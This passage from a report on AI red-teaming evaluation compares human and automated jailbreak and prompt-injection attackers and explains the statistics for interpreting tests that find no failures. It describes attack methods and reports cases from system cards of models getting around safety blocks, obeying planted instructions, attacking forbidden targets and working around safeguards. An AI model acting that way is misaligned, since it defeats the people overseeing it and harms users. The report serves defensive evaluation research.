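Most of these objections do not apply to red-teaming that aims only to discover failures. When testers heard GPT-4o imitate a user's voice, one verified recording was enough to show that the model could do this, regardless of how many attempts they had made or whether their prompts were typical.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* exempts this kind of work. To report a discovery, researchers still need a clear idea of what counts as a failure, and someone has to confirm that the reply meets it. But people can check a handful of transcripts much more carefully than a judge can check thousands. The exemption doesn't apply when someone uses the findings to claim that one model is safer than another, or that a new version has improved.

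### What a report must state

Readers can compare two rates only if both reports give enough detail. The table combines recommendations from the Microsoft team, Nguyen and colleagues, and Maple and colleagues, and adds invented examples for the retailer's agent.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Goals and how testers chose them | 40 kinds of private data, taken from the company's privacy policy |
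| Target and its settings | Version 3 of the agent, with order lookup and the output filter switched on |
| Attacker's access and preparation | Can send customer messages and read replies; practised on version 2 |
| Success criterion | The agent discloses real private data that was not already in the conversation |
| Number of attempts and how they combine | Up to 50 per goal; one success is enough; rates also given for 1 and 10 attempts |
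| Attack settings tried | Six, with a separate rate for each |
| Judge and its errors | TPR and FPR from human-labelled replies, for each agent version and attack |
| Baseline | The same goals, requested plainly 50 times |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error and the results of three complete runs |

Two attacks that make the same number of attempts can use different amounts of computation, because one may also use other models to write prompts or choose among replies. Testers should report that computation separately.

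Evaluators should also keep every prompt, reply and verdict. The Microsoft team had to run new experiments because the existing records were not detailed enough for its reanalysis. With a complete log, another laboratory could apply a different judge or recalculate the rate for fewer attempts. Comparing human and automated attackers requires such records for both, because software can make far more attempts than a person in the same time.

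## Human and automated attackers compared directly

An attacker with a 2 percent chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 23 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 13 attempts and about a 98 percent chance in 200. If a person makes 13 attempts and a program makes 200, the program will look about four times as good even though the two are equally skilled.

Four studies have put people and software on the same tasks. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses records from Crucible, a website where users practise getting past the protections of AI systems. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks by experienced testers from Scale AI on models with special defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) covers a public competition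 and an automated search against the same agents. OpenAI had GPT‑Red attack a copy of the scenarios from a 2025 competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

| | Mulla and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 30 challenges, many of them to extract a secret | 240 harmful requests from HarmBench | 29 scenarios with planted instructions | Scenarios with planted instructions |
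| Target | Chatbots built on various models | Llama 3 8B with each of four defences | Agents with various models and defences | GPT-5.1 |
| People | 1,674 users, most working by hand | Up to three testers per request, 30 minutes each | Over 500 participants, with no common limit | 464 participants, spread over 13 models |
| Software | Users' own programs | Six methods at default settings | One search per scenario, up to 800 queries | GPT‑Red, which could test drafts on the target |
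| Judge | Software checks the extracted secret | Human reviewers and GPT-4o | Software, with human judges for appeals | Software and a model judge in the original competition |
| People's success | 47.6% | 51.7 to 87.9% | 100% together, 75% for the best individual | 13% |
| Software's success | 69.5% | 0 to 68.3% | 69% | 84% |

In each of the four comparisons, people and software had unequal budgets, and at least one other difference could explain part of the result.

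### Crucible's users chose their own method

Crucible's users made 214,271 attempts between February 2024 and March 2025. They could type messages into a web page or write a program to send them. Mulla and colleagues counted success once for each user on each challenge. Only 1.97 percent of individual attempts worked, close to the 2 percent in the opening example, so persistence mattered a lot. One automated session failed 613 times before it extracted a protected database entry. A person working by hand on another challenge got a hidden string on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a game.

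Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The automated average can't be right for the whole dataset, because 868 sessions of that length would contain about 410,000 attempts, almost twice the dataset's total. If the manual figure is correct, automated sessions averaged at most about 72 attempts, which is still nine times the manual average.

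The number of attempts also helped determine which sessions counted as automated. The initial rules labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. A classifier and language models then sorted the less obvious ones. Someone who typed two messages and gave up would therefore count as a manual failure.

Users chose their own methods, and those who can write an attack program probably know more about language models than the average user and may care more about winning. Users automated their attacks in only 347 combinations of user and challenge, about 5 percent of the total. In 187 of these, the user also worked by hand, but Mulla and colleagues counted them all as automated. Including the mixed cases did not create automation's advantage, because their success rate was 63.1 percent, lower than the 76.9 percent for purely automated cases.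 However, some of the successes credited to automation may have begun with an idea that the user tested by hand.

Self-selection can also bias the comparison against automation. A user who solves a challenge by hand in five minutes has no reason to write a program for it, so users tend to write programs for challenges that manual attempts have already failed to solve. This may be why the median successful manual attack was about five times as fast as the median successful automated one. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the mixture of challenges doesn't explain its overall lead, although some of those rates come from only a few users.

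Crucible could test how much automation itself helps by assigning users to a method at random and stopping everyone after the same number of attempts. A second trial with equal working time would show the practical benefit of making attempts faster.

### Whole conversations against single messages

In the Scale AI study, human testers could send as many messages in a conversation as they could fit into 30 minutes. The automated methods could revise their prompts, but each attack had to get the harmful answer in a single turn.

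| Defence | People | Best automated method | All six methods combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The study's main claim is that human attackers had success rates above 70 percent against defences where automated attacks had single-digit rates. The results for LAT and CYGNET fit this claim, but people reached only 51.7 percent on RR, and automated attacks were far above single digits on DERTA. The automated results for CYGNET come from its developers' paper, and those tests may have used different instructions for the model.

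Li and colleagues report that 91.62 percent of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, so people succeeded with a single message in only about 6 percent of all cases. That is similar to the success rate of the best automated method on RR and LAT. Testers limited to one message would have written it differently, so 6 percent probably understates how often they could succeed. Still, much of the gap between human and automated attackers may come from the extra turns.

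Lenient judging can't explain why human attacks succeeded more often than automated ones. A human attack needed approval from the tester, a separate reviewer and GPT-4o, while an automated one needed approval only from GPT-4o and one reviewer. But the human attacks took far more effort. If the first tester used the full 30 minutes on every request, testing one defence would take 120 hours, not counting further attempts or review. Li and colleagues say that human testing cost orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks, and they reject a one-to-one comparison of the success rates.

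*Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by Scale AI, also gave automated attackers several turns of conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as the attacker, succeeded on 97.5 percent of harmful requests to GPT-4o, matching expert human testers. Against the more robust Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best attacking model reached 60.5 percent. Strategies written by experienced people helped the attacking models most against that target. The attackers and targets both differed from those in the earlier study, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of longer conversations. It does show that people's large lead in 2024 did not reflect a permanent limit of automation.

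### Hundreds of people against one search

Nasr and colleagues used 29 scenarios in which an attacker plants text for an agent to read. At least one human participant succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent.

The human attackers had an advantage because there were many of them, while the automated search ran only once per scenario. If each of 200 people independently had a 2 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 98 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have significantly improved the search's result, because outcomes varied greatly between runs.

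Comparing the search with individuals removes this advantage. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. This comparison is still rough because people spent more effort on some scenarios than on others. The prizes also rewarded short prompts, so some participants kept working on attacks that had already succeeded, whereas a program with a fixed budget can stop at its first success.

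A crowd can break a system even when nearly all of its attacks fail, so an average over all human submissions would have given a very different impression. In one challenge, which used GPT-5 Mini at its low effort setting with a defence called Spotlighting, only 0.4 percent of submissions succeeded. Nasr and colleagues warn that inexperienced participants and people who submit attacks repeatedly can dominate such an average.

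### What GPT‑Red's 84 percent was compared with

In the original competition, people made 271,588 attempts for a share of $40,000 in prizes. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if software confirmed the harmful action and a model judged that the agent's reply had concealed it. OpenAI ran GPT‑Red on its own copy of the scenarios and reports success on 84 percent of them, compared with 13 percent for people.

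The 13 percent is hard to reconcile with the competition's results if it means the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues report that people broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 35.1 percent of scenarios, the lowest share for any model. The crowd's figure for GPT-5.1 should therefore be at least that high, unless OpenAI's copy used different scenarios or grading.

OpenAI's paper says it compares average attack success rates, so the human figure may show how often individual attacks worked. Across all 13 models in the competition, people succeeded in 3.2 percent of their attempts and 12.8 percent of the attacks they submitted for judging. The second figure is close to OpenAI's 13 percent, but this could be a coincidence because OpenAI's figure covers only GPT-5.1. If the 13 percent is an average, OpenAI compared a specially trained attacker with a typical entry from a crowd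 of mixed skill. The best participants, or the crowd as a whole, would probably have come closer to GPT‑Red. GPT-5.1 was also added partway through the competition and received fewer attempts than the other models.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 help explain the lead. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote one attack without access to the target. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target and revise them, and GPT‑Red, which OpenAI trained for this kind of work, did better still. People in the competition could also test an attack before submitting it, so access alone doesn't explain the gap. The number of drafts, the attacker's skill and how OpenAI averaged the results could all contribute.

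Before anyone began, the organisers had fixed the user's task, the place where the attacker could insert text, and the harmful action. The result therefore doesn't show whether people or GPT‑Red would be better at finding a new kind of scenario. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT‑Red did not consider.

Software can invent attacks within such limits. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT‑Red with discovering attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning. But people used the same idea in the 2025 competition, where its 4.3 percent success rate was the highest of 27 strategies. People and software seem to have reached this strategy separately.

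### Whether human testers are dispensable

Results like GPT‑Red's invite the argument that automation finds more failures, so developers no longer need human testers. The conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Software finds more failures than people on the same tasks. Crucible and GPT‑Red support this. Scale AI's first study contradicts it for the automated methods of 2024, and in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues the answer depends on whether the search competes with individuals or the crowd.
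2. Software would keep its lead with equal attempts, skill and access. None of the four studies establishes this. A developer may not need it to be true, however, if 200 automated attempts cost less than 13 human ones.
3. Software finds the failures that people would find. The evidence points to partly different failures. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than RR, but Li and colleagues found that people broke it more often. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that people often miss effective but unnatural inputs that software finds with access to a model's internals, while some strategies that people discovered do not emerge from automated methods.
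4. The tasks cover the harms that matter in real use. The organisers of all four comparisons chose the goals beforehand, so the results can't show whether those goals were the right ones.
5. The software does not depend on people for anything else. People defined GPT‑Red's goals and limits. An experienced tester also wrote the conversation that persuaded the models in the study by Kritz and colleagues to act as attackers.

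The evidence supports letting software do most of the repetitive searching, but not removing people from choosing what to search for or checking what the software finds.

### Searching a list of harms and extending it

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) expands on the problem with the fourth premise. Gaikwad, an independent researcher, accepts that automation searches a fixed list of harms better than people do, but points out that a faster search does not reveal that a harm is missing from the list. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population a test was written for and the population that uses the system.

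If the furniture retailer tells its attacking model to look for leaked addresses and unauthorised refunds, the model could find a hundred ways to cause each and never test whether the agent gives Spanish-speaking customers the wrong returns policy. The extra attacks would make the search for those two failures more thorough, but the model would need a new goal to search for other kinds.

Gaikwad draws one precedent from cryptography. For about two decades, academic researchers judged systems mainly by the strength of their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson examined fraud at cash machines and found that criminals almost never broke the mathematics. They exploited faulty implementations, mistakes in deployment and human procedures. Researchers with other backgrounds later found ways to recover a secret key by measuring how long a device takes or how much electricity it uses. Better mathematical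 attacks would not have led to these discoveries.

The other precedents come from medicine. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so the data on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen in the blood through the skin, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

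These cases show that a sound test can provide no information about people or problems it leaves out. They are weaker evidence that only outsiders can correct the omission. The FDA changed its own rule, and testing a more varied group of patients would have revealed the oximeter problem no matter who ran the test. Discovering the oximeters' error was also not enough to get it fixed, since researchers had documented it years before the 2020 study.

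Gaikwad accepts that developers can improve the list by adding missing harms as users report them, but points out that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. If people in one country have no practical way to report a failure, faster updates will not add it to the list. This objection would be weaker if reporting systems turned out to capture harms equally well across languages.

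### The six-language probe

To test whether the gap persists, Gaikwad sent 75 harmful requests from HarmBench to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A classifier labelled none of the 75 replies to the English prompts as unsafe, but it labelled 35 of the 375 replies to the translated prompts (9.3 percent) as unsafe, with between five and eight in each language. The test took about two hours on a laptop.

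Gaikwad's statistical test puts the probability of a gap this large at about 1 in 770 if the true rates were equal. However, the test treats the 375 prompts as independent, although they are five translations of the same 75 requests. Comparing each language with English separately avoids this problem. In Swahili, eight requests gave a different result than in English, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 256 trials. In Tagalog, only five requests differed, also all in the same direction, which has a 1 in 32 probability. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even without combining the languages.

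Errors by the judge are a more serious concern. No native speaker checked the labels, and the classifier was a small model that may work worse outside English. If it wrongly flagged about 9 percent of safe replies in the other five languages, that would produce the whole difference even if none of the replies were harmful. Machine translation could also have changed what some prompts asked for, or hidden failures by losing the slang and local references that a real attacker might use. Gaikwad presents the result as proof that the gap exists in one model, but because the labels were unchecked, it is suggestive at best.

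The probe also tests only part of the objection. It added languages but kept the same list of harms. A person chose the languages, then software translated the prompts, produced the replies and judged them. The result supports testing in more languages, but it doesn't show that people are needed to run those tests, or that a developer's list lacks whole categories of harm.

### Whether models can propose the missing harms

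Language models already write specific goals for OpenAI's attackers, but people choose the categories, such as illicit advice. OpenAI reports that the attacker it trained to test Atlas, its browser agent, can discover new and realistic prompt injections from start to finish. These methods of attack are new, but the company had already decided to study that kind of harm. OpenAI found self-copying injections in 2026 only after it changed the attackers' goal.

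Research on other languages shows the same division of labour. Gaikwad cites an automated method that found up to 195 percent more failures in long non-English conversations than in single English messages, though the length of the conversations may account for part of the increase. People decided to test other languages, and software searched for the failures. For UbuntuGuard, a safety benchmark for African languages, 155 experts from the region supplied the queries. Gaikwad treats this as evidence that local knowledge reveals gaps, but the example doesn't show what a model would have generated if prompted for queries.

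Gaikwad argues that automated testing cannot find what its specification leaves out. This is true of a program that only looks for better attacks on listed goals, but a developer can show a general language model the list and ask which users, languages or harms are missing. The model would probably suggest some useful additions. It is not yet known whether it would notice the same omissions as people who live in the places concerned.

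To test this directly, researchers could remove several known categories from a list of harms, then ask models and people from different countries to suggest what is missing. Experts would judge whether each suggestion described a real harm, without knowing its source. The experiment should also include harms that first came to light after the models' training, since a model might otherwise recall a published list. Gaikwad says the thesis would fail if an automated attacker limited to an English-centred list found local harms as often as evaluators from those places do. None of the comparisons above measures this.

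Developers still use both kinds of attacker. OpenAI plans to keep human and outside red-teaming alongside GPT‑Red. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists two tests from the security firm Gray Swan: an automated attacker called Shade and a recurring public competition. Reflection, Beam's developer, is also sponsoring a three-week contest with large prizes for people who can hijack working agents. The table compares human testers and automated attackers with fixed benchmarks.

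| | Fixed benchmarks | Automated attackers | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Expensive to write well, cheap to run again | Sometimes expensive to train, then cheap per attempt | Expensive for every new round of testing and review |
| Repeatability | High if the items, settings and judge stay the same | Moderate, because separate searches can give different results | Low, because results depend on the people and their instructions |
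| Coverage | Only the cases that someone has written | Many variations on the goals that people supply | Fewer attempts, but testers can leave the assigned list |
| Discovery | Little beyond the failures the items anticipate | New attacks for known harms, with little evidence on new kinds of harm | New attacks and new kinds of harm, within the limits of the testers' knowledge |
| Typical failure | Scores saturate, or test items leak into training data | The attacker repeats one tactic or exploits the judge | Testers miss whole areas and leave no record of the omission |

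## What a test with no failures can prove

The furniture retailer's agent refused all 20 direct requests for another customer's personal details, then disclosed an address to the red team. A null result, meaning a test with no observed failures, cannot show that a model never fails. It can put an upper limit on the model's estimated failure rate if the trials are independent and resemble the cases the tester cares about.

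### The rule of three

If a model fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a null result leaves plausible:

p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three divides 3 by the number of requests to give an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95 percent confidence, when no failures are seen. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For the retailer's 20 requests, the limit is 15 percent, or 14 percent by the exact formula, so an agent that gave in to one direct request in seven could still have passed.

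*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety benchmarks. If a model had no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.6 percent, or one in 174. If it had none on the largest suite in Kaur's comparison, which has 2,100 questions, the limit would be one in 701.

A model that passes every prompt in a test can still have a low failure rate. One that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59 percent chance of passing all 520 prompts in a test, since 0.999^520 ≈ 0.59. If a million people each sent it one such prompt, it would fail about 1,000 times.

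### How far a clean result should shift belief

To measure how much a result should change anyone's mind, Kaur uses the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the result if the model is risky, divided by its probability if the model is acceptably safe. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. In Kaur's main example the safer model fails half as often as the riskier one, because a 50 percent reduction is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. With failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a null result on 520 prompts gives

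ratio = (0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77.

Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower the probability of the riskier one from 50 to 44 percent. With rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the likelihood ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls from 50 to 7 percent. The same test with no failures is therefore strong evidence about common failures but weak evidence about rare ones.

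Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift our beliefs on a fixed budget. The strongest evidence of safety a benchmark can provide is finding no failures on as many prompts as the budget allows. The table shows how many independent prompts different claims require.

| | Riskier model fails 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it passes 520 prompts | 0.5% | 59% | 95% |
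| Prompts that reduce its chance of passing below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Prompts that shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| By a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| By a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The last three rows assume that the safer model fails half as often. If it never failed, the numbers would be about half as large, but the overall conclusion would be the same.

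Kaur says that how far a test must shift the odds depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the result must shift the odds by a factor of 100. AdvBench has too few prompts to do that, even for a failure rate of 1 in 100.

Finding no failures in 100,000 prompts could not even double the odds for failures rarer than about 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is this rare, since the rates for dangers such as help with biological weapons are contested and largely unmeasured. If a harm is this rare, Kaur wants developers to stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other kinds of evidence.

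Comparing two models' failure rates takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. A tester using AdvBench would have only a 23 percent chance.

### Why one failure in 520 can favour the safer model

According to Kaur's abstract, a test with no failures is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure once the failure rate is high enough. At a rate of 1 in 100, the single failure isn't evidence of danger, so the comparison doesn't show that a test with no failures outweighs evidence of danger, though a reader could easily take it that way.

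In 520 prompts, a model that fails 1 percent of the time should fail about 5.2 times, and one that fails half as often about 2.6 times. One failure is fewer than either model would be expected to produce, and it fits the safer model better. The likelihood ratios confirm this:

| Riskier rate, with the safer rate half as high | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Favours the safer model 13.7 to 1 | Favours the safer model 6.8 to 1 |
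| 1 in 1,000 | Favours the safer model 1.3 to 1 | Favours the riskier model 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Favours the safer model 1.03 to 1 | Favours the riskier model 1.9 to 1 |

Kaur calculates that a test with no failures carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure at the 1 percent rate. That figure is the ratio of the logarithms of 13.7 and 6.8, two results that point in the same direction. With 520 prompts, a test with no failures outweighs a failure that points in the opposite direction only at rates between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. Kaur mentions the change of direction in the body of the paper but not in the abstract.

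A single failure is much more informative than a null result about whether the model can produce a harmful output at all. If a red team's procedure raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time, a reproduced failure raises the odds that the model can produce the output by a factor of 20. When failures are rare, a null result is almost no evidence either way, because a model that can produce the output would probably have passed too.

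### Counting campaigns instead of prompts

Suppose the retailer fixes the address leak and brings in a new red team, which holds 600 conversations and finds no failures. These conversations are not 600 independent trials, because the testers chose each attack based on earlier replies. The rule of three therefore doesn't justify a 0.5 percent limit on the failure rate.

For adaptive testing, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply. A second independent trial has to start from the beginning with a different operator or, for software, a different random seed, and share nothing with the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favour by counting each message as a trial.

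The retailer's eight testers ran one campaign if they pooled their notes, and at most eight if they worked separately. For eight campaigns, the exact formula gives up to a 31 percent chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed. Eight may still be too high a count, because testers with the same instructions tend to miss the same things.

Campaigns can still provide strong evidence from very few trials. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign finds a failure in an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it reports one in an acceptably safe model. After n clean campaigns,

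ratio = ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))^n.

Kaur works through some invented rates to show how this behaves. They are not measurements of any real red team.

| q₁ | q₀ | Clean campaigns | Shift in the odds towards safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 9 times |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 2 | 81 times |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.5 times |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 5 | 7.6 times |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | Any number | None |

Suppose a red-teaming campaign has a 0.9 chance of reporting a failure if the model is the riskier one and a 0.1 chance if it is the safer one. One clean campaign then divides the odds that the model is the riskier one by nine, because 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence for a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000. If the campaign's chances are instead 0.9 and 0.85, five clean campaigns provide less evidence than that single one.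 Such a campaign reports failures in nearly every model, perhaps because its judge is too lenient or its requests are harmless, so a clean result is unlikely for either model.

An attack success rate measured on vulnerable models resembles q₁ but does not measure q₀. GPT‑Red's 84 percent success rate against GPT-5.1 shows it is a powerful attacker. To weigh a clean result from GPT‑Red on a newer model, a reader would also need to know how often it reports success against a model that is safe enough.

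### Testing on a model known to fail

A tester can measure q₁ with a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous ability or flaw. The retailer can use the old version of its agent, which disclosed the address in 38 of 100 replays. It could give the new testers either version without telling them which. If they find the leak in nine of ten campaigns on the old version, a clean campaign on the new one is meaningful evidence that the leak is gone. If they find it in only two of ten, a clean campaign raises the odds that the leak is gone by a factor of 1.25 at most, even if the testers never raise a false alarm.

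Ten campaigns give only a rough estimate of q₁. Nine successes in ten are compatible with a true q₁ as low as about 0.56. If q₁ were that low and q₀ were 0.1, one clean campaign would shift the odds by a factor of about 2 instead of 9.

The rate for safe models is harder to measure, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptably safe. When testers can only put an upper limit on q₀, Kaur advises using that limit, which gives a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence. A positive control can also be too easy, since testers who reliably find the old address leak might still miss a subtler one. A new model may also recognise the test and behave better than the control did.

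According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls, but almost none publish how often their tests catch the known problem.

### Related prompts and unfamiliar cases

Benchmark prompts are often variations on a few templates. If the retailer's 20 requests were one question in 20 wordings, and the agent treated them all alike, the test would amount to a single trial. Survey researchers estimate the loss of information with the design effect:

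design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. With groups of 25 and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4, and the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones. This method is approximate. For an exact limit, Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the groups directly.

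In Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts, which implies a rate between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and in one of the four cases about half the responses were harmful. The rate per response matters most to users, because they receive individual responses, but Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful.

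A null result is also not, by itself, evidence about prompts that the test left out. If the retailer's 500 English items had produced no failures, the failure rate on similar English requests would probably be below 0.6 percent. But if a tenth of customers write in Spanish and the agent fails every one of them, the overall rate could still exceed 10 percent.

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of text similarity, benchmark prompts resembled one another 3.1 to 3.5 times as much as they resembled the real messages. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, which is unsurprising, since most people don't ask chatbots for harmful material and the benchmarks contain little else. They could still represent real attacks well, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real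 attacks to compare them with, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

### What developers publish

Kaur reviewed nine reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result, presumably the one for Claude 2, included the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the reports described how strongly related the trials were. Kaur calls the review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately, so readers can't yet check which results it counted.

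OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several tests in which Astra had no failures. In one, a second model blocks a command as unsafe, and the tested model has to decide what to do next. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5 percent of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. In another, the model finds a message board with instructions to misbehave, such as by disclosing private information. Sol followed them in 52 percent of runs and Astra in none. The accompanying text gives percentages but not the number of runs, which readers need to apply the rule of three.

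For the hacking test in which Astra never attacked a forbidden target, the minimum number of runs can be worked out from the card. Astra solved its assigned problem in 1.3 percent of runs at maximum effort. Even one success in fewer than 75 runs would round to a higher percentage, so there must have been at least 75 runs. If there were exactly 75 and they were independent, the upper limit on Astra's rate of forbidden attacks would be just under 4 percent.

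Sol attacked the forbidden targets in 55.4 percent of runs at the same effort, so it serves as a positive control. A model with Sol's rate would have practically no chance of completing 75 runs without an attack. Astra's 75 runs without one are therefore convincing evidence that it behaves better than Sol on this test, but much weaker evidence against attacks that happen once in several hundred runs.

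Another result in the card shows that a measured rate of zero can be unreliable. In simulated workplaces, Astra disrupted a service in 0.0 percent of cases when it had no instructions on when to ask the user for approval, and in 0.3 percent when it had them. The instructions are meant to prevent accidents, so they probably didn't cause the disruptions. More likely, Astra occasionally disrupts services either way, and in the runs without instructions it didn't do so or did so too rarely to show after rounding.

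Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The card also gives 95 percent confidence intervals for its fixed jailbreak tests and shows how the results of its adaptive tests change with the number of attempts. It reports that a Gray Swan test used 1,810 curated attacks, and that the success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for Sol.

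In the summary of its September system card, Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, and that its internal monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception by Mythos 5.1. The monitoring did detect Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. The summary doesn't give the number of completions Anthropic monitored or the share of such cases the monitoring would catch.

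The upper limit on the failure rate depends on how many completions a monitor checks and what share of failures it recognises. If it checks a million independent completions and finds nothing, the rule of three gives a limit of three failures per million. If it recognises only a tenth of failures, the limit rises to 30 per million. Anthropic classed the result of a test of automated influence campaigns as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people.

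OpenAI recommends that reports on outside evaluations state which claim a test was designed to support and what evidence shows that the result is valid. Kaur proposes a more detailed form for null results, with the exact counts, the unit of a trial, the upper limit on the failure rate and the strongest claim the test supports. Kaur says that laboratories would mostly be reporting data they already hold. This is true of the counts, but measuring how a procedure performs on safe and unsafe models would often require new experiments.

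### What official guidance asks for

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The duties began to apply to new models in August 2025. Enforcement starts on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

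The code lists benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies as examples of suitable methods, but does not require each of them for every risk. It does require open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. Developers must also test their safeguards under attack, and put at least as much effort into elicitation as people who might misuse the model could.

The code requires evaluations to be accurate within the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. Its examples of how to show this include large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, and a description of how the test differs from real use. The code doesn't set a minimum sample size, and its examples don't include testing the procedure on a model known to fail. But signatories must give some outside evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, which could serve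 as a positive control for tests of the safeguards.

Before release, a developer must send the EU's AI Office all relevant results, an explanation of how it ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can show what a test looked like, but if the model failed 1 percent of trials, they would contain no failures about 95 percent of the time.

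The code also reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin. A model with greater dangerous abilities could still meet this condition if the benchmarks are saturated. The code requires a safety margin for measurement errors and no other known difference that would materially increase the risk.

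US and UK guidance is voluntary too. The draft NIST released for comment in January 2026 covers only automated benchmarks. It advises evaluators on setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST developed statistical models for estimating uncertainty, which can also show how difficult individual items are. It published a separate manual in September for planning exercises with human testers.

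The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls uncertainty estimates critical and wants evaluators to use realistic scaffolds and test across languages and cultures. The government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) addresses security risks such as planted instructions, and the government intends it to help create a global standard.

Official advice on benchmarks doesn't necessarily apply to red-teaming. NAAIMES (2026), the July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, even automated ones, or how to interpret results. An evaluator would still need other guidance to decide how many red-teaming campaigns without a failure are enough.
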